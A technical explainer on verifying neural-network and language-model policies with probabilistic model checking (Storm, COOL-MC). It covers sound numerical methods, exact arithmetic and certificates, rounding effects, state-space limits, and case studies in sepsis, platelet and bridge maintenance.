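In the slow example, p is 0.0000001 after one round and 1 − y is 0.0000002. Their ratio is 0.5, so the lower and upper bounds coincide and the method finishes at once. The same happens with the two alternating states. The gain is smaller for the robot because its start and ledge have quite different values. After four rounds the interval runs from 0.1111 to 0.1156, compared with 0.11 to 0.12 for interval iteration.

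*Optimistic value iteration* starts with ordinary value iteration, guesses an upper bound by adding a small margin, and tests the guess. Suppose the robot's lower values are 0.11 and 0.55. Adding 0.01 gives 0.12 and 0.56, and one more round turns these into

0.2 × 0.56 = 0.112

0.5 × 0.12 + 0.5 = 0.56

Neither value has risen, which proves that both guesses are upper bounds. If one had risen, the method would have run more rounds and tried again. When the first guess succeeds, the method takes little more computation than ordinary value iteration. In the slow example, the test rejects every guess below 0.5, so the program runs about as long as interval iteration but does not accept a wrong answer.

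Storm's settings list all three methods as options for MDPs. In a test of Storm 1.6.2 on 96 benchmark problems, each with limits of 30 minutes and 12 GB, the ordinary methods and the sound ones each solved 73. Beyond these 73, the ordinary methods gave four results that were wrong by more than 0.1%, and the sound methods gave two. The target precision was looser for the sound methods (10⁻³) than for the ordinary ones (10⁻⁶), so the test doesn't show that the sound methods would solve as many problems at equal precision.

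Sound methods can still give wrong results because computers round numbers. A double-precision number has about 16 significant digits, and an error of 10⁻¹⁶ in each iteration can grow to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ in the slow example. A program can keep the interval valid by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up.

### Fractions and certificates

Elimination with fractions avoids rounding and returns 1/9 for the robot. Storm does this with the switch `--exact`, and PRISM also has an exact mode. The numerators and denominators can become very long during the calculation, and Storm's documentation warns that the running time may increase significantly. In the same test of 96 problems, exact arithmetic produced no wrong results but solved only 43. It did not support 14 and ran out of time or memory on the other 39.

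Another exact method in Storm, called rational search, starts from an approximation. Suppose an ordinary solver returns 0.1111 and 0.5556 for the robot. Storm looks for simple fractions nearby, finds 1/9 and 5/9, and substitutes them into the equations. They satisfy the equations, so they are the solution. If they did not, Storm would compute a better approximation and try again.

A result computed as a fraction is only as accurate as the input probabilities. If a modeller writes 0.33 for 1/3, exact arithmetic gives the exact answer for 0.33. For chains built in Python, Stormpy has a matrix builder that accepts fractions, and the modeller should pass it 1/3 as a fraction. Converting a stored decimal to a fraction would preserve the decimal's rounding error.

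Exact arithmetic is well suited to an argmax policy because the network only selects rows of the transition matrix, whose probabilities are usually short decimals from the model file. A stochastic policy's floating-point softmax outputs become fractions with large powers of two in the denominator, so exact arithmetic on its chain tends to be much slower.

A certificate lets someone confirm a result without trusting the program that computed it. For an upper bound, it consists of a number u(s) ≥ 0 for each remaining state, and the checking program only tests whether

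u ≥ Au + b

If the test succeeds, u is at least the true probability in every state. The probability of reaching the target within 0 steps is 0 in these states, so u is an upper bound on it. If u is an upper bound for k steps, then Au + b is an upper bound for k + 1 steps, and so is u, because u is at least as large as Au + b. By induction, u is an upper bound on the probability for every number of steps, and therefore also for unlimited time.

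A certificate for a lower bound l needs more than the test l ≤ Al + b. A robot stuck on the ledge would pass with l = 1, since 1 ≤ 1, although it never falls. The certificate must also include evidence that runs leave the remaining states. It can assign each of these states a distance, and the checking program then checks that each has a transition to another with a smaller distance or to a state with value 0 or 1. The program must also confirm the values 0 and 1.

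For the robot, the bounds 0.11 and 0.112 for the start and 0.55 and 0.56 for the ledge pass these tests:

| State | Lower bound | Update of the lower bounds | Update of the upper bounds | Upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| Ledge | 0.55 | 0.555 | 0.556 | 0.56 |

Checking a certificate takes one pass over the transitions. The program can use fractions without them growing in size, because it never reuses its results in later calculations. The main requirement is storage for two bounds and a distance per state. The method extends to MDPs if the upper inequality holds for every action, and u then bounds the maximum over all policies. A certificate does not show that the chain was built correctly from the network, which needs a separate check.

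### Three meanings of "exact"

Papers that contrast model checking with simulation often call the model checking results exact because they contain no sampling error. This is a weaker guarantee than a proven error bound, which is itself weaker than a result computed as an exact fraction.

| Meaning | Possible result in the slow example | What it assumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No sampling error | 0.0000001, 0.083 or 0.5, depending on the solver | the chain contains every reachable state and the right probabilities |
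| Proven numerical bound | an interval that contains 0.5 | in addition, a correct graph search, a sound method and controlled rounding |
| Exact fraction | 1/2 | in addition, input probabilities stored as the intended fractions |

All three also assume that the software has no bugs and that the model describes the environment.

D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues write in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (2025) that probabilistic model checking can provide hard guarantees, whereas sampling provides statistical ones. A proven interval always contains the true value, but a 95% confidence interval can miss it. Ordinary value iteration, although a model-checking method, gives neither kind of guarantee. In the slow example, 1,000 simulated runs would give about 0.5 with a margin of 0.03, a far better estimate than 0.083, but they would take about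 five billion steps.

Gross describes Storm's results as correct "up to a small numerical error". This is probably true for most chains in this field, whose runs end within a few hundred steps, but Storm does not guarantee it when used in the ordinary way. An analyst who needs a guarantee should use a sound method or `--exact` and say so when reporting the number.

### Rounding in the network

The network computes its outputs before the model checker starts, usually in single precision, which gives about seven significant digits. For a stochastic policy, the resulting rounding errors cause errors in the transition probabilities.

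Suppose a policy produces the slow state by almost always waiting, with probability 0.0000001 of success and the same probability of failure at each step. It should wait with probability 1 − 0.0000002, but the nearest single-precision number is about 1 − 0.000000179, so the row adds up to about 1.00000002. If the checker uses these three numbers as they are, it computes a probability of 0.0000001 / 0.000000179, or about 0.56, for eventual success and the same for eventual failure. A test that allows row sums to deviate by 10⁻⁶ would not detect the error.

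Converting the outputs to double precision or to fractions, then dividing each by the sum of its row, restores the value 0.5 here. Storm's `--explchecks` switch tests whether the probabilities in each state sum to 1. A further check, that the probabilities of all possible endings sum to 1, exposes the error in the example.

The deployed program may sample actions with probabilities slightly different from the network's outputs. If it compares those outputs with a 24-bit random number, each action's probability is a multiple of about 0.00000006. Success might then get one such unit and failure two, which would make the true probability of success 1/3.

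To bound the effect, let δ be the largest total probability by which a row of the checked chain differs from the same row of the deployed policy's chain. Over t steps the error is at most tδ, by the coupling argument for dropped actions. Without a step limit, we can replace t with the expected number of steps until the outcome is decided. The robot's outcome is decided within two steps on average, so a δ of 10⁻⁷ changes its fall probability by at most 2 × 10⁻⁷. From the slow state, reaching an outcome takes five million steps on average, so the same δ allows an error of up to 0.5.

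#### Probabilities that become zero

Softmax gives every action a positive probability in theory, but a computer may round a very small one to 0. In single precision, this happens when an action's output is more than about 104 below the highest. In half precision, which some programs use to save memory, a difference of about 17 is enough.

Computing an action's probability as 0 removes its transition from the chain. If the action leads to failure and the task has no safe ending, the probability of eventual failure drops from 1 to 0, and the graph search returns this 0 without numerical error. The result is right if the deployed program also computes 0, since it then never takes the action, but a program that uses higher precision might take it.

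The program that builds the chain should therefore list every available action whose probability is 0. An analyst can then build the chain with and without these actions and compare the results, which will hardly differ for a property with a realistic step limit. If the probability of an unbounded property changes from 0 to 1, it is better to use a step limit, as in other tasks without a safe ending.

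#### Argmax decisions that depend on the machine

For an argmax policy, the saved gaps between the two highest outputs show where rounding might change the action. We still have to decide how small a gap must be for this to be a risk.

There is a standard bound for a sum of n products, each a weight times an input. In single precision, the computed sum differs from the true one by at most about

n × 0.00000006 × (sum of the absolute products)

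and this holds for any order of addition. With 64 inputs and all weights and inputs between −1 and 1, the error is at most 0.00025. Two outputs of such a layer that differ by more than 0.0005 will therefore come out in the same order on every machine that uses single precision throughout. For a deeper network, one carries the bound from layer to layer, multiplying it by the sizes of the weights and adding each layer's own rounding error. Some graphics cards multiply with fewer digits, and the constant in the formula is then larger.

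In states where the gap between the two actions is too small for this guarantee, the builder can keep both, as for a permissive policy. The minimum and maximum probabilities then bound the probability on every machine.

Some networks avoid the problem. Gross describes building blocks for networks with whole-number inputs, such as a pair of neurons that outputs 1 if a variable is at least 3 and 0 otherwise. If all the weights are also whole numbers and no intermediate result exceeds about 16.7 million, single precision represents every result exactly. The order of addition then doesn't matter, and only exact ties still need a rule.

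## What limits the size of the problem

In the published experiments, building the chain takes most of the time, and the number of transitions largely determines how much memory the check needs. Solving the equations rarely prevents a check. The most detailed figures are from 2022, when Gross, Jansen and their co-authors ran COOL-MC on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. The last column of this table is their build time divided by the number of states in the chain.

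| Task | MDP: states | MDP: transitions | Chain: states | Chain: transitions | Build (s) | Check (s) | Build per state (ms) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen Lake | 17 | 152 | 14 | 34 | 0.25 | 0 | 18 |
| Smart Grid | 271 | 10,144 | 40 | 176 | 0.48 | 0 | 12 |
| Stock Market | 14,760 | 89,506 | 130 | 377 | 0.3 | 0 | 2.3 |
| Taxi | 8,576 | 39,608 | 252 | 507 | 4.78 | 0 | 19 |
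| Crazy Climber | 57,344 | 499,712 | 8,193 | 32,772 | 175 | 0 | 21 |
| James Bond | 172,032 | 3.2 million | 159,744 | 1.1 million | 1,997 | 0.28 | 12.5 |
| Collision 10 × 10 | 1,077,628 | 119 million | 1,000,000 | 29 million | 3,106 | 226 | 3.1 |
| Collision 11 × 11 | 1,885,813 | 212 million | 1,771,561 | 52 million | 3,909 | 314 | 2.2 |
| Collision 12 × 12 | 3,148,444 | 360 million | 2,985,984 | 89 million | 6,619 | failed | 2.2 |

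### Fewer states or only fewer transitions

In Taxi, the policy reaches 2.9% of the states and keeps 1.3% of the transitions. The randomness comes from where each new passenger appears, and the chain has only about two transitions per state.

Fixing the policy removes almost no states in the collision task. The chains have exactly 10⁶, 11⁶ and 12⁶ states, one for every placement of the agent and the two obstacles, which have two coordinates each. The obstacles move over the whole grid whatever the agent does, and the agent evidently visits every square too. Fixing the policy still removes three quarters of the transitions, because it keeps only one of the agent's four moves in each state. That reduction was enough for Storm to check the 10 × 10 chain on the laptop, where it ran out of memory on the MDP.

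The saving also depends on how the policy behaves. COOL-MC's guide repeats the 10 × 10 task with a network trained for only two episodes, and that chain has 100,000 states. An agent that never left a single row or column would give this number, since there would be 10 possible squares for the agent and 100 for each obstacle. The better-trained network's chain is ten times as large, and its agent collides after 471 steps on average, compared with 291 for the network trained for two episodes.

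### Where the time goes

Building the 10 × 10 chain took 93% of the total time. The construction uses only the network's output, so a larger network makes each query slower but adds no states. At the network sizes in these experiments, queries should take only a small part of the time per state. A network with four layers of 512 neurons has about 0.8 million weights, so a processor that does ten billion multiplications a second needs about 0.08 ms for the multiplications in one query, compared with the 3.1 ms per state that the 10 × 10 task took.

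The James Bond task took 12.5 ms per state, although its network had the same number of layers and neurons as the collision task's. Its states are small images with 19 variables, whereas the collision task has seven. In Gross and Spieker's 2024 experiments, the Freeway and Avoidance networks both had two layers of 64 neurons, but with one action per state, Freeway took 20 ms per state and Avoidance 2.4 ms. Freeway's states are also images. Most of the time is therefore probably spent evaluating the PRISM model and converting its states, in which case a smaller network would hardly help.

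Code that runs between the model and the network can take far longer than either. In one test of his bridge-maintenance policy, Gross replaced one input, the year within the budget cycle, with a fixed value. The resulting chains had 18,000 to 27,000 states, and the query took 1,788 to 2,540 seconds, or about 90 ms per state. Without the replacement, the same query took 1.6 to 2.1 ms per state. Gross doesn't explain the difference, but overwriting one number should take almost no time, so the preprocessing code is the first place to look.

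Querying the policy is the bottleneck in some cases. For example, a small language model in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* needed about 15 minutes per state.

### The cost of expanding every likely action

Gross and Spieker's times show how much longer the build takes for a stochastic policy. They include the check itself, which was negligible.

| Game | Most probable action only | All actions of the policy | Whole MDP in Storm, no network |
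| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Freeway, reach the other side | 2.5 s (20 ms per state) | 11 s (22 ms per state) | 0.06 s |
| Crazy Climber | 146 s (18 ms per state) | 1,313 s (32 ms per state) | 0.4 s |
| Avoidance | 1.5 s (2.4 ms per state) | 1,325 s (85 ms per state) | 2.0 s |

Avoidance takes almost 900 times as long with all actions as with only the most probable one. The chain has 25 times as many states, and each state takes about 35 times as long. The extra time per state is partly due to more transitions, since the MDP has 98 per state and the chain for the most probable action has 14. The rest must come from the program, and Gross and Spieker name the building process as the part to optimize.

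The last column suggests how much faster it could be. Storm builds and checks the whole Avoidance MDP in two seconds. A program could build this MDP once, run the network on all 15,625 states in batches and use the resulting probabilities to weight the rows. That should take seconds instead of 22 minutes, provided the whole MDP fits in memory.

### Why the number of states explodes

Each additional variable multiplies the number of possible states by the number of values it can take. Ten copies of the five-state robot in one model have 5¹⁰ combinations of positions, or about 9.8 million. If none of them ever takes the detour, up to 4¹⁰ combinations remain, or about a million. The policy reduces the base from 5 to 4, but the number of states can still grow exponentially with the number of robots.

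In the collision task, each obstacle added to the 10 × 10 grid multiplies the number of states by 100, so a third obstacle would bring it to 100 million. If that obstacle moved like the other two, the number of transitions would increase almost 400-fold, to about 11.6 billion. At 3.1 ms per state, building the model would take three and a half days, and a single copy of the transitions would need about 185 GB.

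Actions multiply in the same way. The bridge model offers four kinds of maintenance for each of three bridges, which gives 64 joint actions, 63 of them within the budget. A fourth bridge would raise the number to 256. Applying the policy makes the model much smaller because it keeps only one joint action per state. The MDP has 50.9 million transitions, while the largest chain in Gross's baseline checks has 227,468.

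### An estimate before building

The following calculation gives a rough idea of whether a check is feasible:

1. Estimate the number of reachable states, n. If constants in the PRISM file control the size, build a few small versions and extrapolate.
2. Build a few thousand states of the real model. Divide the time by the number of states expanded to get t, and the number of transitions by the same number to get b.
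3. The build will take about n × t.
4. The chain will have about n × b transitions. Allow 16 bytes for each as a bare minimum (eight for the target's number and eight for the probability), and about 150 bytes for the whole check.

The 150 bytes per transition comes from the 2022 laptop, where 8 GB was enough for 52 million transitions. It is a cautious figure for planning, and other properties or versions of Storm may need less. The checker needs several times the minimum because it makes extra copies of the transitions, for example to search the graph backwards.

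We can test the method by predicting the 12 × 12 run from the 11 × 11 run. The 12 × 12 chain has 12⁶ = 2,985,984 states. At 2.2 ms per state, the build should take about 6,590 seconds, and it took 6,619. At 29.6 transitions per state, the chain should have about 88 million transitions, and it had 89 million. One copy of the chain needs only 1.4 GB, but at 150 bytes per transition the check would need about 13 GB. From this estimate, the user would have known before the 110-minute build that the laptop might fail to check the chain, as it did.

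The number of states alone doesn't reliably predict how much memory model checking needs. In his study of turn-based games, Gross could check an MDP with 101 million states and 247 million transitions, but ran out of memory on one with 32 million states and 517 million transitions.

Multiplying the ranges of all variables gives an upper limit for n, but the number of reachable states can be far lower. In Gross's platelet model, the ranges allow 12.4 billion combinations. The MDP has only 1.7 million reachable states, and the chain induced by the policy has even fewer.

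### Remedies and their price

**Batching and caching** reduce the time spent on queries. Batching helps in proportion to the network's share of the build time, so it makes little difference when the network takes 0.1 ms of every 3 ms. A cache stores the network's output for each observation, so states that share an observation need only one query. For example, if a model has a step counter that runs from 0 to 100 and the network doesn't read it, up to 101 states share each observation. The cache can also be reused when the user checks another property or changes a probability in the environment. It takes up memory, and any change to the network or its preprocessing makes it invalid.

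**Coarser variables** reduce the number of states. Using three condition levels instead of ten for each bridge would cut the combinations of conditions from 1,000 to 27. Gross suggests this because the policy's failure probability hardly changed, from 0.03547 to 0.03542, when its input distinguished only three levels for the first bridge. But the bridges in that test still deteriorated through all ten levels, so it doesn't show whether the failure probability would change in an environment model with only three.

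Coarsening the model can change the answer considerably. Suppose an unrepaired bridge has a 0.1 probability of dropping one level each year, and we merge three levels into one. To keep the average time the same, the bridge must leave the merged level with probability 1/30 per year. The probability of passing through all three levels within five years is 0.009 in the original model, where this takes three separate drops, but 0.156 in the merged model. A modeller who coarsens a variable should therefore compare both versions on a case small enough to check in full.

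If a property has a **bounded horizon**, meaning it concerns only the first k steps, the builder doesn't have to expand states that are at least k steps from the start. The result is still exact for that limit. But the chain doesn't get much smaller when a run can reach most states quickly. On the 10 × 10 grid, an obstacle can cross from one corner to the opposite one in 18 steps, so a limit of 100 steps leaves the chain about as large as before. Either way, a short limit makes the check fast. For James Bond, whose property had a limit of 15 steps, the check took 0.28 seconds.

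**Stopping construction where the property is decided** can make the chain much smaller. Gross's chain has 27,856 states for checking whether any bridge ever fails, but only 5,174 for checking whether any bridge ever becomes poor, because construction can stop as soon as one does. Building and checking the smaller chain takes 6.5 seconds instead of 51. However, each property needs a separate chain.

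**Fewer initial states** make the chain smaller only if runs from different starts visit different states. The three bridges each start in condition 7, 8 or 9, which gives 27 combinations. Starting them all in condition 9 would remove some states from the early years, but the bridges can still deteriorate through 8 and 7 later. If the chain for all starting states is too large, one can build a separate chain for each one and keep only the result. This lowers peak memory, but the program has to rebuild the states that the chains share.

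For stochastic policies, one can also send rare actions to a sink state, which gives an interval instead of a single probability.

### Whether the limit has moved

The largest chains for neural policies in recent case studies are much smaller than those of 2022:

| Study | Largest chain: states | Transitions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collision 11 × 11, 2022 | 1,771,561 | 52.4 million |
| Turn-based games, 2025 | 6,720 | not given |
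| Language models as policies, 2025 | 691 | 1,899 |
| Platelet ordering, 2026 | 5,209 | 41,987 |
| Bridge maintenance, 2026 | 27,987 | 219,568 |

The sepsis model is in the same range, with 717 states in its whole MDP. In 2026, Hudák and colleagues worked with larger models, up to 1.56 million pairs of state and memory node for the drone, but they checked small controllers extracted from the networks.

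The recent case studies were meant to apply the method to new kinds of problem, not to find the largest chain it can handle, so these sizes do not mean that the limit has fallen. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* warns that sufficiently large state spaces remain a problem despite the incremental construction. Gross names the number of states and transitions as the limit on checking networks written by a language model. His procedure also needs the optimal actions, which Storm computes on the whole MDP, so the size of the MDP remains a limit even when the induced chain is small.

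The sepsis, platelet and bridge studies used 16 GB of memory, twice as much as in 2022. At 150 bytes per transition, that is enough for about 107 million transitions, so the 12 × 12 collision task would probably fit now. But doubling the memory allows a grid only about 12% wider, because the number of states grows with the sixth power of the grid's width. A server with 1 TB of memory could handle a grid of roughly 24 × 24, but building the model would take almost five days at 2.2 ms per state.

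Time can also run out before memory does, as it did after 24 hours in the full Pokémon battle. The battle with 20 hit points took about 60 ms per state, and at that rate 24 hours allow only 1.4 million states.

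## What the method has found in applications

In three studies published in 2026, Gross applied COOL-MC to sepsis treatment, blood platelet ordering and bridge maintenance. He trained one network per task with proximal policy optimization. Storm could still solve all three MDPs completely, so the best possible value is known for each. The figures below come from these studies, which include *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*.

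| | Sepsis | Platelets | Bridges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MDP: states | 717 | 1,684,220 | 156,579 |
| MDP: transitions | 112,821 | 20.4 million | 50.9 million |
| Chain: states | 717 | 5,209 | 27,856 |
| Chain: transitions | 35,045 | 41,987 | 227,468 |
| Network (layers × neurons) | 4 × 512 | 3 × 256 | 4 × 512 |
| Main query | patient survives | stock at zero within 200 steps | any bridge fails within 20 years |
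| Trained policy | 0.8751 | 0.029 | 0.0355 |
| Best policy | 0.8751 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0 |

### Three trained policies and their best possible values

In the sepsis model, a treatment combines one of five fluid doses with one of five doses of drugs that raise blood pressure. The probability of survival ranges from 0.633 under the worst policy to 0.8751 under the best, and the trained network reaches the maximum. The network first learned to imitate an optimal policy computed by Storm, then trained for 25,000 more episodes in which a shield replaced every suboptimal choice with an optimal one. The simulated patients therefore received optimal treatment even when the network chose wrongly, so good training returns were not evidence that the network had learned anything.

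Checking the network's own choices reveals suboptimal ones, because the chain contains all 717 states and a suboptimal choice in any of them would lower the survival probability from the initial state. Only a loss in rarely visited states could disappear when that probability is rounded to four decimals.

Storm also computed bounds that hold under every treatment policy in this model. At least 52.7% of patients pass through a state with low blood pressure, and at most 46.7% survive without ever entering the worst quarter of states for organ failure. Different policies may attain different bounds, and a policy that attains one is not necessarily good. For example, at least 5% of patients die without severe organ failure, but a policy could reach this minimum by causing severe organ failure in patients before they die.

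In Gross's platelet model, a blood bank orders stock each weekday before it knows the day's demand. Platelets expire after five days. Each day takes two steps, so 200 steps are 100 days. The policy's probability of an empty store is 2.9%, about 100 million times the optimum of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Simulation would estimate the policy's own probability well enough, since about 29 of 1,000 runs would end with an empty store. But it could not measure the optimum, because at that probability an empty store would occur about once in three billion runs.

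The 2.9% refers only to states labelled "empty", and a shortage can occur without reaching one because each day's order arrives right after that day's demand. If the store holds 6 units, demand is 8 and an order of 10 is on its way, two units of demand go unmet, but the next state has 10 units in stock. The label can apply only after a day without an order, such as any Saturday or Sunday. The training penalty does count unmet demand, at 5 per unit, along with expired stock, at 1 per unit. Its best average was about 47 per 100-day episode, which corresponds to about 9 units of unmet demand, 47 expired units, or some mixture. An expected-reward query for unmet demand alone would separate the two.

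Gross also computed the probability that the store runs empty without ever having held fewer than five units before. It is 0.015, about half the total probability of running empty, and he concludes that an operator would get a warning in the other half of the cases. The share of cases with a useful warning is at most about half, however, because the until formula covers the whole run. The cases he counts as having a warning include those in which the store drops to four units in the first week, recovers, and suddenly runs empty two months later.

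In Gross's bridge model, each of three bridges has a condition rating from 9 (excellent) to 0 (failed). The probability that some bridge becomes poor is 36%, that one becomes critical 12%, and that one fails 3.55%. A neglected bridge loses at most one level a year, so it becomes poor and then critical before it fails, and failure takes at least seven years from the starting conditions. About 30% of the runs in which a bridge becomes critical end in failure, even though there is a policy that prevents all failures within the same budget.

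The probability of ever using up the budget is about one in a million, which Gross takes as a sign of cautious spending. The fallback rule for unavailable actions could also explain this. The network's most frequent choice costs 4 units a year, while the budget is 10 units for four years. With 2 units left, that choice is unavailable, so COOL-MC substitutes the first action in order, which is to do nothing on all three bridges. The budget then stays above zero because the network chose an action that exceeds it. Counting the states in which the network chooses an unaffordable action would distinguish the two explanations.

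### What the explanation methods add

All three studies investigate why the network acts as it does. *Pruning* disconnects one input from the network and checks the resulting chain. *Permutation importance* swaps an input's values between states and records where the chosen action changes. *Gradients* measure how strongly a tiny change in an input affects the output. *Action labels* mark each state with the chosen action so that a query can refer to it. *Action replacement* replaces one action with another wherever the policy chooses the first, and *remapping* changes the network's input but not the environment.

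For the sepsis network, the most important input in 93.4% of states is the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours. The study treats this as a hidden weakness, because the network may be continuing the last dose instead of responding to the patient. That is possible, but the network's choices are optimal within the model. It received only one fixed set of feature values for each state, so any input that distinguishes these sets is enough to reproduce the right actions. Checking this chain cannot show whether the rule would work for real patients, whose values lie between the sets.

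Pruning the platelet network's input for either of the two freshest stock levels raises the probability of an empty store from 0.029 to about 0.3. Pruning the input for the pending order has no effect, from which Gross infers that the policy has learned not to rely on it. A simpler explanation is that, in the model, yesterday's order has already arrived as the freshest stock when the policy next decides, so the pending order adds no information.

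Action labels can reveal choices that a simulation would never show. The platelet policy first orders 19 units after an expected 400 million steps, or roughly 550,000 years. Gross also reports that it never orders seven of the sizes (his discussion says six), based on an infinite expected time until their first use. But the expected time is also infinite if the policy has only some chance of never ordering a size. A reachability query would distinguish the two cases, since it returns 0 only for sizes that the policy never orders.

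Replacing every order of 14 units with one of 6 hardly changes the probability of an empty store. Gross concludes that the policy places these orders when there is plenty of stock. It places them in 11.8% of the reachable states, but that percentage counts rare and frequent states equally. The expected number of such orders in 100 days would show how much the replacement changed.

The clearest finding comes from remapping the year in the bridge model. When the network always reads a year from the last four of the 20, the probability of failure rises from 3.55% to 7.5%. The policy has evidently learned to cut maintenance near the end. This makes sense under its reward: a bridge in condition 5 or better cannot fail within four years, so repairs at that point cost money and bring nothing before the episode ends. Real bridges remain in use after year 20, though. Simulated episodes would show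 few extra failures, because they stop before the neglect has consequences. A direct query for the condition in which the policy leaves the bridges would be

```
P=? [ F (year=20 & "any_poor") ]
```

The gradients suggest that the network's output depends more on some bridges than on others. When bridge 2 is the one in poor condition, the condition of bridge 1 still has the most influence on the output. When bridge 3 is in the worst condition, its condition ranks only sixth in influence among the seven inputs. A separate failure probability for each bridge would show whether this bias is harmful.

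### Accuracy and the states a policy reaches

In Gross's weight-writing study, two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, wrote neural networks from the PRISM file, the property and a description of the task. Each model wrote three networks for each of three tasks: Frozen Lake (an MDP with 17 states), a taxi with two jobs (8,560 states) and a simplified stock market (14,551 states). Model checking with Storm showed that all 18 networks attain the best possible probability, which is 0.822 for Frozen Lake and 1 for the other two tasks.

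For each network, Gross also measured accuracy, the share of undecided states in the MDP in which the network's highest output belongs to an optimal action. Two of the taxi networks have an accuracy of only 39%, yet they always finish both jobs. To finish with probability 1, a taxi has to act optimally in every state it reaches, so the errors must lie in states it never enters or in states where the network picks an unavailable action and the fallback is optimal. Many errors can be harmless, since the taxi policy of 2022 reached only about 3% of the states.

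The opposite happened with the fuel requirement, which forbids carrying a passenger with less than four units in the tank. One network met it with probability 1 although its accuracy was only 37.9%. The language model then received a list of states with wrong actions and edited the weights, which raised the accuracy to 98.4% but lowered the probability to 0. The MDP for this property has 6,880 states, so at most about 110 states with wrong actions remained. A probability of 0 means every run fails, which can happen if even one of these states lies on a stretch of road that every run uses. The language model then received Storm's result, and its next edit restored the probability to 1.

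Even 100% accuracy would not guarantee that a policy reaches its goal. Gross calls an action optimal if taking it, and acting optimally afterwards, attains the best value. Suppose the robot could also wait at the start. Waiting once does not lower the best value it can attain, so waiting counts as an optimal action there. A robot that waits forever therefore has 100% accuracy in the only state it visits, but never reaches the goal. The taxi could fail in a similar way by endlessly circling past the petrol station and refuelling each time.

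Two of the six taxi networks complete two jobs with probability 1 but three jobs with probability 0. Each network takes the number of completed jobs as an input. In the two-job model, the run ends when this number reaches 2, so the network's actions after that point do not affect the result. In the three-job model, which has 16,496 states, the run continues after the second job, so those actions matter. The fault can be found only by changing the model, because neither more simulation of the two-job model nor a more precise check of the two-job property would reveal it.

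Once the model and the requirement are right, though, a single simulated run exposes a policy that fails with probability 1. In this study, model checking has a real advantage in the positive results. Any number of successful runs would still leave open a small chance of failure, but when model checking reports a success probability of 1, its graph search has ruled out that chance for the model.

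The networks are small, with at most two layers of 32 neurons, and the language models often made errors in writing them. Of 95 answers, 40 had the wrong shape, usually because a matrix had one or two rows too many or too few. Gross adds that the PRISM models are public, so the language models may have seen them, or policies for them, during training.

### Language models that choose the actions

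A language model can also act as the policy. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, a program writes the current state into a prompt that explains the task and asks for the name of an action. A second program reads the action from the reply, or uses a default if it finds none. The researchers ran five small open models locally with Ollama and fixed the random seed so that the same prompt always produced the same reply, which makes the policy deterministic. The result therefore applies to the model with that seed and prompt, since a different seed may produce a different policy.

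The table gives the probability of a failure and, in brackets, the number of states in the chain. The time per state is the total time to build and check the chain divided by the number of states.

| Policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | Player falls into the water | Trader goes bankrupt | Seconds per state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 (6) | 0.98 (17) | no result after 5 hours | 5.7 to 899 |
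| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 (11) | 0.97 (17) | 0.15 (691) | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Gemma 3n | 1 (11) | 0.96 (17) | 0 (48) | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 (11) | 0.96 (17) | 0 (94) | 0.8 to 1.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 (11) | 0 (4) | 0 (48) | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Network trained by reinforcement learning | 0 (252) | 0.18 (14) | 0 (130) | at most 0.02 |

DeepSeek-R1 is the smallest of the five but by far the slowest, probably because it writes out its reasoning before it answers.

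On Frozen Lake, four of the models do hardly better than chance. By calculation, a player who picks every move at random falls into the water with probability 0.986. Mistral never falls, which is better than the trained network, but it never reaches the goal either. Its chain has only four states and ten transitions. The only policy that stays within four squares and never falls is to answer "up" on every square of the top row, which gives exactly ten transitions. The player pushes against the wall and slides left and right along the edge forever.

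The zeros in the other columns need the same caution. A full tank holds ten units, so a chain of 11 states in which the taxi runs out of fuel shows only that it drove from ten units to none. The two models that avoid running out of fuel drive in a loop. Their chains have one transition per state, so no new passenger appears at random, and the taxi apparently never completes a job. The only instruction in the prompt was not to run out of fuel. DeepSeek-R1's zero also depends on the default action, which replaced two unusable replies. In the stock market, a trader who never buys cannot go bankrupt either. Checking the probability of success as well as failure would distinguish a safe policy from one that does nothing useful.

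These results are weak evidence about current language models, which are far larger and more capable than the five tested in 2025. The models in the weight-writing study produced optimal Frozen Lake networks on the first attempt, although writing a network's weights is a different task from choosing each move directly.

### Noise in quantum policies

A quantum policy computes its action probabilities with a quantum circuit, and hardware errors can change these probabilities. In *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross calculates them for an assumed type and level of noise, then weights and merges the actions as for any stochastic policy. He compares three quantum policies with three ordinary ones on Frozen Lake, Freeway and a skiing game.

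The experiments covered four kinds of noise. A bit flip swaps 0 and 1 with some probability, and a phase flip changes the sign of one part of the quantum state. Depolarizing noise applies one of three such errors at random. Amplitude damping lets a 1 decay to a 0. Bit flips and depolarizing noise consistently made the policies worse, whereas a low level of amplitude damping sometimes improved them. On the skiing game, a quantum policy with damping did 27% better than the ordinary network, but the noise may not explain the whole difference because the policies themselves differ.

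Our robot shows how noise can help. Suppose a single quantum bit decides its route at the start, with 1 for "short" and 0 for "long", and that it takes "short" with probability 0.7. On the ledge it goes back with probability 0.9, as before. Noise of strength 0.1 just before the measurement then has these effects:

| Noise | "short" at the start | Probability of a fall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0.70 | 0.078 |
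| phase flip | 0.70 | 0.078 |
| depolarizing | 0.673 | 0.075 |
| bit flip | 0.66 | 0.073 |
| amplitude damping | 0.63 | 0.069 |
| amplitude damping, with 0 for "short" | 0.73 | 0.081 |

Bit flips and depolarizing noise bring the action probabilities closer to equal. This helps the robot because its preferred action is the risky one, but it would harm a policy that usually chooses well. Damping always makes the action with the value 0 more likely, so its effect depends on which action that is. In Gross's experiments, the noise acts at every gate of the circuit, where even a phase flip can alter the final probabilities.

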